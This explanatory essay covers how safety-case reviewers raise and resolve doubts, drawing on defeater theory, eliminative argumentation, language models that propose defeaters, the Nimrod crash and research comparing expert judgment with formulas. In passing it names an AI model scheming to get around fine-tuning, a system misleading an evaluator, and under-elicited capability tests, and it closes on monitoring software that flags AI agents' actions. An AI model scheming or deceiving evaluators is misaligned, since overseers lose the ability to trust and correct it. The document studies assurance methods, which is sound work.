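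The term "defeater" comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied defeasible reasoning, in which good premises support a conclusion that new information could still overturn. Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones, and Henry Prakken later drew attention to a third kind, undermining defeaters. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), a report for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, applies all three to safety cases and illustrates them with the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. The last column of the table gives equivalents for a cyber inability case.

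| Kind | What it attacks | Harry's citizenship | Cyber inability case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his citizenship | Attackers have already used the system to break into a network that had defeated them before |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The developer tested an older version of the system |
| Undercutting | The inference from the evidence to the claim | Harry's parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | Attackers could get more out of the system than the testers did |

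Only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. Even if Harry's parents were foreigners, he could have become British later by living in the United Kingdom. Similarly, undercutting an inability case does not show that the system is dangerous, and defeating one of Carlsmith's premises does not show that there won't be a catastrophe.

The kind of defeater also determines what would answer it. Testing the current version of the system would answer the undermining defeater in the table, but not the undercutting one if the testers worked the same way as before.

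### Eliminative argumentation

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues applied this idea to safety. In their method, which engineers now call eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it.

The report's main example is a computer program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the block runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully. Goodenough and colleagues listed eight defeaters:

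- Each of the four blocks might contain an egregious error. These are rebutting defeaters, and the test eliminates three of them.
- Running every block successfully might not prove that the blocks are free of such errors. This undercutting defeater fails because the proof follows from the definition of an egregious error.
- The method of judging whether a test succeeded might be unreliable, the results might come from a different version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran might be wrong. Nobody has yet eliminated any of these three undermining defeaters.

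Four of the eight defeaters have been eliminated, so confidence in the claim is 4/8. Following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, the report calls this a Baconian probability. It does not mean the claim has a 50% chance of being true. It also can't be simplified to 1/2, because 1/2 would mean people had found only two reasons for doubt and eliminated one.

The same test looks very different in terms of ordinary probability. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an egregious error, the claim was about 99.6% likely to be true before the test and 99.9% likely after it. Goodenough and colleagues preferred the count because they could better explain with it why the test should increase confidence. The count is a better guide to the remaining work, but someone deciding whether to use the program also needs to know how likely it is to fail.

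### What happens to a doubt in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method of building and assessing safety cases, and the one that Barrett and colleagues used in their confidence calculations. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out what should happen when someone has a doubt:

1. The reviewer attaches her doubt to a particular part of the case. At this stage it can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".
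2. That part of the case now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top one.
3. Someone investigates. They either dismiss the doubt as unwarranted or sharpen it into a more specific defeater, with its own argument and evidence.
4. The investigation ends in one of three ways. If the defeater is false, it is refuted, and the case stands. If it is true, it is sustained, and the developer must change the case and perhaps the system. If the developer cannot remove the problem but the risk is small enough, he can accept it as a residual doubt.

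A refuted defeater stays on record so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the developer answered it. A residual doubt needs a written justification that covers how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, allow no unrefuted defeaters in a finished case except residual doubts, and expect developers to eliminate all but negligible risks. A developer with a deadline will still be tempted to call an awkward defeater a residual doubt, so someone else should approve each one.

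#### Exact defeaters and defeaters of defeaters

The defeaters that reviewers raise in this way are exploratory. They cast doubt on part of the case, and refuting one removes an objection without proving anything new. An exact defeater is the precise negation of a claim, so refuting it proves the claim. For example, to show that a newly installed light works, an engineer can start from the exact defeater "the light is faulty", list every way it could be faulty and rule out each one, though the proof holds only if the list is complete.

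A defeater can also have defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an author arguing that a light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all fine. A reviewer objects that any of the three might work now but fail soon. The author replies that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. This answers the objection about the bulb, but the objection remains open because the switch or wiring could still fail. The author also has to rewrite the original claim, because it didn't specify how long the light should last.

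The author's reply helped because he disputed a particular part of the objection. If he had only answered that the light does work, he would have repeated the claim she doubted.

### From "the tests feel too easy" to a defeater

Suppose a reviewer is reading a cyber inability case based on Goemans and colleagues' template. Part of the evidence is that the system scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on tasks about software vulnerabilities. She has no reason to think the score is wrong, but writes next to it, "The tests feel too easy."

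Taken literally, her comment helps the developer, since a system that fails easy tasks is less likely to be dangerous than one that fails only hard ones. When he points this out, she realises she meant that it was too easy for him to get a low score. He asks what gave her that impression. She had noticed that the evaluators gave the system one attempt at each task and only basic tools. She doubts that they drew out the system's full ability. AI researchers call such a failure under-elicitation.

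Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, judges a defeater by whether it gives concrete information about what is wrong, where in the argument the problem lies and why it matters. The reviewer can now supply all three:

- **What:** The evaluators did not draw out the system's full ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities.
- **Where:** The inference from the low score to the claim that the system would not make attackers more effective.
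- **Why:** Attackers can make many more attempts, give the system better tools and perhaps train it further on their own data.

This is an undercutting defeater. The score is correct, so the developer can't answer her by checking it again. He could ask a separate team to repeat the tasks with the time and tools of a serious attacker.

Suppose the baseline is 20 tasks out of 50, and the system originally solved 11. If it solves 12 this time, the developer has a good case that the defeater is false. If it solves 27, the defeater is sustained, and he has to give up this inability argument and rely on safeguards instead. A score of 17 is harder to interpret. It is below the baseline, but so far above 11 that a better-equipped attacker might well exceed 20. The developer could run a stronger test, or try to justify accepting the remaining uncertainty as a residual doubt.

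Even a score of 12 may not end the argument. The developer would use it as a defeater against the reviewer's third point, that better tools and more attempts would make a difference. The reviewer might reply that the new team had only two days. If that was too short to build good tools, her reply defeats the developer's defeater, and her original one is unresolved again.

### Applying the method to frontier AI

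Barrett and colleagues doubt that AI developers can find enough defeaters by themselves, because a team writing a safety case is trying to show that its own system is safe. They compare the team to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as there is also a prosecutor. The team should first search for weaknesses itself, for example by imagining that the case has failed and identifying the most likely reason. Experts elsewhere in the company should then challenge the case, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The developer revises the case after each round.

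An external review of a missile defence system offers some evidence that outsiders help, since it discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This single success does not show how often such reviews miss something. The comparison with a courtroom also assumes that both sides are well matched, whereas an AI developer usually knows far more about the system than an outsider and may control what the outsider can see.

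Their checklist of 19 questions covers fallacies, uncertainty about the future, gaps in the case and cognitive biases. One question is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, since "uplift" might be defined more strictly in the higher-level claims than in the evidence supporting them. Another prompts the developer to check whether similar tests have under-elicited a capability before. A reviewer who felt only that the tests were too easy might have recognised her worry in that question. But the checklist covers only problems that its authors thought of.

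#### Which defeater to investigate first

A long case may have dozens of open defeaters, and even a small fragment needs about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that attack a step in the reasoning, and then take those that would require the widest changes if they turned out to be true. They rank the rest by a score:

priority = (probability that the defeater is true + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort

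Each term can also have a weight. One comparison, using illustrative figures, involved two defeaters to the claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and shut the system down within a week. The first, that new attacks sometimes go unnoticed for many weeks, scored (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38. The second, that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure, scored (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85. The first scored higher, so the developer should investigate detection first.

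The gains in confidence barely affect these scores. Without them, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and the ranking would be the same. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the gains were about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and advised teams to test different weights. Adding the two terms is also questionable, because a defeater that is 90% likely to be true can get a high score even if resolving it would hardly affect the case. Multiplying the terms would avoid this.

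#### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues set up a panel of 50 simulated experts to estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters in Goemans and colleagues' template is to be true. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated all the experts, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each expert gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and answered again, for up to five rounds. This imitates the Delphi method, which normally uses human experts.

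| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut the system down | 67% |
| Evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers cannot see all the ways people enhance the model | 62% |
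| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

The first seven estimates are too close together to help set priorities. When the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times, the results for each defeater typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points, enough to change the order. Three of the defeaters are also about what "may" happen, and it is unclear what would make such a statement false.

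Barrett and colleagues saw the small variation as a strength because other people could reproduce the estimates. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. On 100 forecasting questions from Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts, but those questions had definite answers, unlike several of the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues suggested adding human experts to the panel.

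### Language models that look for defeaters

Language models can also propose defeaters, which may help a reviewer recognise a worry she cannot yet put into words. Shahandashti (2024) found in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* that GPT-4 Turbo interpreted the notation of eliminative argumentation well and could generate several types of defeater.

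In 2025 Viger reported an assessment of 171 generated defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. About 52% gave concrete information on what, where and why, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. Eight practitioners tried the method while working on safety cases and added about 32% of the suggestions. In that study, about 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% came only from the model.

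Viger argues that using a model in this way is fairly safe, because an invented problem creates false doubt, which at worst leads to too much caution. Bloomfield's *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025) gives reasons for more concern. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find defeaters for claims from a real project report. They identified many of the same core risks and the general class of the defeater he considered most important, but missed the defeater itself. He also warned that almost anything might be a defeater, that long lists can swamp the important ones, and that reading persuasive suggestions can replace thinking.

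Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters neither model had found, using a method biologists use to count fish. They tag one catch, release it and see how many tagged fish turn up in the next. A small overlap between the two catches suggests a large population. With lists of about 40 defeaters, he estimated a total of about 70. He called the figure speculative and not meaningful in itself. It is probably too low, because models trained on similar data tend to find the same defeaters.

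Experts also disagree about which generated defeaters are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares the marks that two experts gave to the defeaters in Viger's dataset. Each expert marked the what, where and why as absent, generic or specific. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the "why" of the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same mark in 42 of 75 cases, slightly fewer than chance would predict. Each expert gave most of the 75 the top mark, so they broadly agreed that the reasons were good but not on which ones were too generic.

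Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the marking, using defeaters the experts had agreed on. It reproduced expert marks fairly well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on average. This could make marking more consistent, but a well-written defeater is not necessarily important. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly concluded that language-model methods were promising but had limited coverage and still relied on human judgment. The 171 defeaters date from a 2024 study, and today's much stronger models would probably find more, but that would not settle which ones deserve a reviewer's time.

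### Nimrod: a finished case that missed the hazard

In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing everyone on board. Its completed safety case had failed to deal with the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, quote the official inquiry's explanation that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were only documenting what they already knew, and the safety case became a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

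A reviewer could have challenged this assumption without knowing about the fire hazard. Her defeater would have been that 30 years of successful flying does not show that the aircraft has no fatal flaw. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a rule that shows how strong this objection is. If a system has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about 50%. By this rule, a fleet that had gone 30 years without a particular kind of failure would have only an even chance of avoiding it for another 30. Justifying a stronger claim would have required examining the design.

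The defeater would have given them a reason to look for the hazard, but they might still have missed it. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts replaces the question of whether the sub-claims support the top claim with the question of whether anyone has identified all the doubts. People who were sure the aircraft was safe could also have filled in a list of defeaters as routinely as they filled in the safety case, choosing doubts they knew how to answer. If a developer has refuted every defeater without changing the case or the system, a reviewer should ask who chose the defeaters.

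### Who has to prove what

Assurance 2.0 puts most of the burden of proof on the developer. A single uninvestigated doubt leaves the top claim unsupported, and the reviewer does not have to show that the system is dangerous. This is reasonable because the developer claims the system is safe and has the system, the test results and the staff to investigate. This rule would have helped someone who was uneasy about the Nimrod but could not name the hazard.

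One objection is that anyone could then block a release for ever by entering one vague doubt after another. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) put more of the burden on the challenger. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 requirements for documenting a defeater, arranged on a card under who, what, when, where, why and how. The challenger should give her reasons and assumptions, explain how serious the problem is and define the conditions in which it applies. They want these details partly to prevent frivolous challenges and partly because nobody can test or rebut a doubt without them. They have tried the cards on two case studies of their own but have not yet studied how other people use them.

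These approaches are compatible if the standard for entering a doubt is lower than the standard for keeping it open. A reviewer could enter "the tests feel too easy" immediately, as long as she attaches it to the tests and agrees a date by which she and the developer will try to make it specific. To keep it open after that date, she would need to say what might be wrong, where, and why. Otherwise the doubt can no longer delay the case as a defeater, though the person deciding on the release may still have to consider it.

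Some doubts are too vague to enter as defeaters. Viger's example is that an unconsidered factor somewhere in the case might undermine one of its claims. This is true of every safety case, sound or flawed, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a particular case is flawed. Viger contrasts it with the objection that a cruise control case does not consider incorrect inputs from the sensors. "The tests feel too easy" is much less precise than the cruise control objection, but it is specific enough to enter because it would not apply to every safety case.

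People also disagree about whether evaluators should see the defeaters the developer has already refuted. One of Bloomfield's colleagues argues that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", so evaluators should receive the finished argument without the disputes behind it. But a reviewer with a vague worry would benefit from seeing whether someone had already raised it and how the developer replied. She could form her own view first and then read the old defeaters, which the Assurance 2.0 software can hide or show.

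Gohar and colleagues would also keep a record of rejected challenges and note what should make people reconsider a defeater that is unresolved or might change. For instance, an answer to an under-elicitation defeater may stop being good enough when attackers get better tools.

### Whether counting removed doubts justifies confidence

In eliminative argumentation, the count of eliminated defeaters depends heavily on how the author arranges the argument. Goodenough and colleagues showed this with the example of a program that has four blocks but only two possible paths through them, and a test that covers one path. If the author argues block by block, the test eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters. If he argues path by path, it eliminates one of two. The evidence is the same and one defeater remains either way, so 3/4 is no better than 1/2. They concluded that people should not use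 these counts to compare arguments.

A count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A developer who has eliminated 4 out of 8 defeaters could add 10 easy ones, refute them all and report 14 out of 18 without making the system any safer. Goodenough and colleagues recognised that the measure should account for how likely or important each defeater is, but left this for later work.

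Barrett and colleagues left open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in a case or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer depends on whether the earlier figure already allowed for that doubt. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in an inability claim, and 4 of the 10 percentage points of doubt come from possible under-elicitation. If the developer completely refutes that defeater, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 0.90 ÷ 0.96, or about 94%. If the reviewer had never thought of under-elicitation, discovering it might lower her confidence from 90% to 86%, and the refutation would only bring it back to 90%. Her confidence might even stay below 90%, because finding one serious doubt that everybody had overlooked suggests there may be others.

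The quality of the search matters more than the number of doubts it removes. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a safety case contains a serious flaw. An outside team with a 70% chance of finding such a flaw searches and finds nothing. The odds of a flaw fall from 1:4 to 0.3:4, or a probability of about 7%. If the developer's own staff had searched instead, with only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the probability would have fallen only to about 18%, even if they had refuted 50 defeaters.

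## When expert judgment beats a model

Sometimes a reviewer with twenty years in the field doubts a formal argument but can't give a specific reason to reject it. The official then has to choose between her judgment and the argument. Psychologists have studied a similar choice for almost a century by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas usually do at least as well. These predictions were about patients, students and prisoners, whose outcomes researchers could check. The result may therefore not apply to an argument about AI catastrophe, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to trust a model over a dissenter.

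### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 Illinois prisoners who had been out on parole. He scored each prisoner by counting how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

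In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 comparisons of the two methods. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the evidence, so everyone who applies it gets the same answer. Either method can use any kind of evidence. For instance, a formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn, provided it always gives that impression the same weight. The formulas matched or beat the clinicians in every comparison except one, and that apparent win for the clinicians later turned out to be a statistical error.

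William Grove and colleagues later searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared clinicians' predictions of people's health or behaviour with a formula's. They found 136, on topics including medical diagnosis, parole violations and bankruptcies. They excluded studies in which each side had information that the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinicians had everything the formula used and more, and the formula never had information that the clinicians lacked. Grove and colleagues took the median difference in accuracy in each study and counted it as a tie if it was smaller than the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

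By this standard, formulas predicted better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The full report in 2000 gave almost the same split. The eight studies favouring clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and training and experience made little difference to how clinicians compared with the formula. Meehl and his allies counted ties in favour of formulas because formulas are usually cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason for a hospital to choose a formula, but it is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know which prediction to believe.

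*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists other reviews that reached similar conclusions, including one of counselling tasks by Ægisdóttir and colleagues. That review covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than expert judgment.

In medicine, expert judgment and models can be much closer in performance. In the few studies that have compared doctors with clinical prediction rules (formulas that help with diagnosis), the rules were rarely better. Usually the method that cleared more patients of disease also missed more people who had it.

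### Why formulas often win and doctors come close

Much of formulas' advantage over people comes from consistency. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then wrote a formula for each clinician that imitated the weight the clinician gave to each of 11 test scores. Although each formula only applied its clinician's own weights consistently, the formulas were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they imitated.

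Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies of formulas like these and also found them more accurate than the people they imitated. They found no clear evidence that the advantage was smaller for experts than for novices. The advantage was usually modest. In most of the medical, business, educational and psychological tasks they list, replacing the judge with the formula changed the correlation with the correct answer by less than 0.1, and in some tasks the judge did better.

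Formulas are also good at using weak clues. People with enough experience usually notice a strong, simple clue, but they find it hard to detect a slight tendency across hundreds of cases and apply it consistently. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, give an example from Pennsylvania, where parole interviewers rated prisoners on their risk of committing another crime. None of the ratings correlated above 0.06 with the prisoners' behavior over the next year. A formula that used only three facts about each prisoner reached 0.22, which is better but still weak.

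Doctors often do better than parole interviewers because they can examine the patient. In one study, a critical-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctor had taken a history and physically examined the patients, which may have revealed useful signs that the system did not include. Dawes and colleagues point out that such a result cannot show that people are better at combining evidence, since a formula with the same information might have beaten the doctor. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive.

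Some of the difference also comes from how researchers measure success. A cautious doctor who calls many patients ill will catch more disease than a formula with a stricter threshold, but will also raise more false alarms. A count of correct answers may then favour whichever threshold suits that group of patients, even if the doctor and the formula are equally good at telling who is ill.

### Broken-leg cases

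Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare. A broken-leg case is one in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model omits.

An AI safety case can also miss a "broken leg", a fact left out of the argument that undermines its conclusion. Suppose a developer argues that a system cannot help attackers because it failed every hacking test. A reviewer knows that the testers gave it no internet access, and that customers will get a version with full access. She doesn't need a theory of AI to see the problem, and the developer can check her fact in minutes. If she had said only that the system seemed cunning, she might still have been right, but nobody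 could have told whether she had noticed a broken leg or just had a bad feeling.

People too often think they have found an exception that justifies overriding a formula. Suppose a formula answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and an expert reverses 20 of its answers. If she chooses them no better than at random, she corrects about 4 mistakes and makes about 16 new ones, so the score falls from 80 to about 68. To break even, she has to pick cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate. She has to be more selective when the formula is more accurate. If it is right 90% of the time, she has to find cases in which it is wrong five times as often as usual.

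Experiments suggest that experts override models too readily. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people to pick out past winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award. They told everyone that choosing the player whose team had finished higher would give the right answer 70% of the time. On average, people did worse than if they had always followed this rule, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who did not, apparently because they used it less. Dawes and colleagues report similar results for clinicians who could see a formula's answer and adjust it, though they acknowledge that researchers have tested this in only a few settings.

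Dawes came across one reason for the mistake while screening applicants to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon. The screening rejected anyone whose grades and test scores were too low. To test it, he secretly sent his colleagues some applicants who had failed the screening but had a special strength that the scores missed. His colleagues rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, another above it had a comparable one.

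An applicant's special strength looks decisive when someone considers that applicant alone, but much less so when they compare the applicant with others. Similarly, a reviewer who wants to reject a safety case because the system once misled an evaluator should ask how many earlier systems did the same and caused no serious harm after release. If most did, the incident is a weak reason to overrule the case, although it may still be a good reason to investigate.

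### The bail judges

The best field test of overruling a model covers 37,855 bail decisions that 62 judges made in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020 (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023). For each defendant, the judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm used facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record. The judge could also see information the algorithm did not use, including details of the charges and notes about mental illness.

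Judges often overruled the algorithm. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The law required them to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, so the researchers had a clear measure of success. The researchers counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

#### How the study measured judgment

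Simply comparing misconduct rates would favour strict judges, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct even if she predicts badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of them go on to miss court or get arrested. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a misconduct rate of 15%, her choice of whom to release made the result worse by 3 percentage points.

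The second rate is hard to find because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done on release. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges working a given shift saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a particular risk score, and their results show roughly how that whole group would behave. Where no judge released the whole group, the researchers compared judges to see how misconduct rose with the release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

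Without using the random assignment, the researchers could have said only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They got similar results when they extended the trend in different ways and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

#### What the judges added

On average, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overruling recommendations at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

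The better judges overruled the algorithm no less often than the weaker ones, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers built a new algorithm that predicted each group's decisions using only information the original algorithm had. Like Goldberg's formulas, it imitated the judges. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they were using relevant information the algorithm didn't have.

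A survey gave some idea of what this information was. The better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether defendants could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to memorable cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges showed no such drop. A safety reviewer who has just read about an alarming AI incident could easily overreact in the same way when she assesses the next system.

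Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify which judges belonged to the better 10%. They found the estimates for individuals too imprecise and reported only the share of judges on each side. Nobody has a record of 600 checked disagreements with AI risk arguments. An official who believes that a dissenter is one of the exceptional few will usually have much less evidence than the bail researchers had about any of their judges.

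### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but found that they mostly agreed. They set two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable clues about what will happen.
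- The person must have had a good opportunity to learn those clues, through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and gradually identified the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A supervisor who ignored the nurses because they could not give reasons would have made a serious mistake. The interviews also suggest that when someone's intuition conflicts with a model, asking which past cases this one reminds them of, and what happened in those cases, may reveal more than asking why they disagree.

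Long-range political forecasters fail the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor was proud of his ability to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A safety reviewer faces a milder version of this problem. If the developer holds back every system she objects to, she never finds out which ones would have been safe, and may come to think all her objections were right.

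Skill in one task often doesn't carry over to a closely related one. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. An engineer who can tell early that a training run will fail has learned from many runs, but those runs gave her no practice at predicting how a society would respond to a rogue AI system. She may feel equally sure of both judgments. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable guide, because people cannot tell from the feeling alone whether an intuition comes from skill.

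An expert can meet both conditions and still do worse than a model, because the conditions show only that she is likely to have real skill, not that she has more than the model. Kahneman and Klein point out that algorithms also beat people in highly predictable environments, where people do well until their attention lapses. Their example is automatic transport systems at airports.

The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's AI model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Up to 6 September, the model predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms better than the center did, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. It predicted the storms' strength about as well as the center did.

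### Whether the results transfer to AI risk

The models that beat experts had a big advantage over arguments about AI takeover, because people could fit them to known outcomes or at least test them afterwards. Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building a useful prediction formula. The table applies four of them to the bail algorithm and to Carlsmith's argument. The fifth is that the formula must be worth the investment.

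| Condition | Bail algorithm | Carlsmith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar past cases | Earlier defendants in the same city | No past case of AI disempowering humanity |
| An outcome people can measure reliably | A missed court date or a new arrest | Permanent loss of human power, by 2070 |
| Confidence that the list of variables is adequate | Factors that predicted misconduct in past cases | Six premises that Carlsmith chose by judgment |
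| Little risk that change will make the formula obsolete | The city has updated it several times | AI systems change greatly within a year |

Carlsmith's argument meets none of the four conditions, and its six probabilities are expert judgments. An official who prefers Carlsmith's 5% to a dissenter's 0.1% is therefore choosing one person's judgment over another's, and Meehl's results give him no basis for that choice.

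Someone could object that formulas have beaten experts even when the formulas' inputs were opinions. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions, and the weights came from judgments about earlier research. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who fully recovered, while the hospital's psychiatrists did so for only 52%. Perhaps combining Carlsmith's six judgments by a rule is similarly better than making a single overall guess.

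This is possible, and it is the best argument for extending Meehl's results to AI risk. But Wittman could check her scale against the outcomes of 343 patients, and nobody can check a takeover argument this way. A rule also gains much of its advantage by treating hundreds of cases consistently, whereas Carlsmith's argument covers only one. His overall estimate varied with his mood, and splitting it into six parts would not fix this if his mood also affected each part. He could reduce the variation by choosing all six numbers again on several days and averaging the results, which would give his estimate some of a formula's consistency.

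The failure to transfer does not help the dissenter either. Clinicians used to tell Meehl that a published formula might not work for their own patients. Grove and Meehl replied that a clinician's mental formula has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because it also comes from other patients and nobody has tested it. A dissenter's feeling that AI will not take over is as untested as Carlsmith's premises, and it concerns the long-range course of history, where Kahneman and Klein trust intuition least. Without other evidence about the dissenter's judgment, the official should give her dissent a likelihood ratio close to 1.

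#### What does carry over

Dawes and colleagues urged people to use their judgment to improve their models instead of adjusting each answer afterwards. If a dissenter knows something about how governments respond to disasters, she should use it to change her probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, and then multiply the premises' probabilities again. Other people can then see how much difference her knowledge makes. If she only lowers the final figure, nobody can tell whether the change reflects her knowledge or just her discomfort.

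Meehl's results apply more directly to the parts of a safety case that produce many checkable outcomes. Suppose a developer uses software to flag suspicious actions by its AI agents, and staff can dismiss the warnings. After a few thousand warnings, the developer could compare the staff with the software, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm. It would have to investigate a random sample of the dismissed warnings to learn which dismissals were mistakes. Until staff have shown that they dismiss the right warnings, the research gives no reason to assume that they improve on the software.

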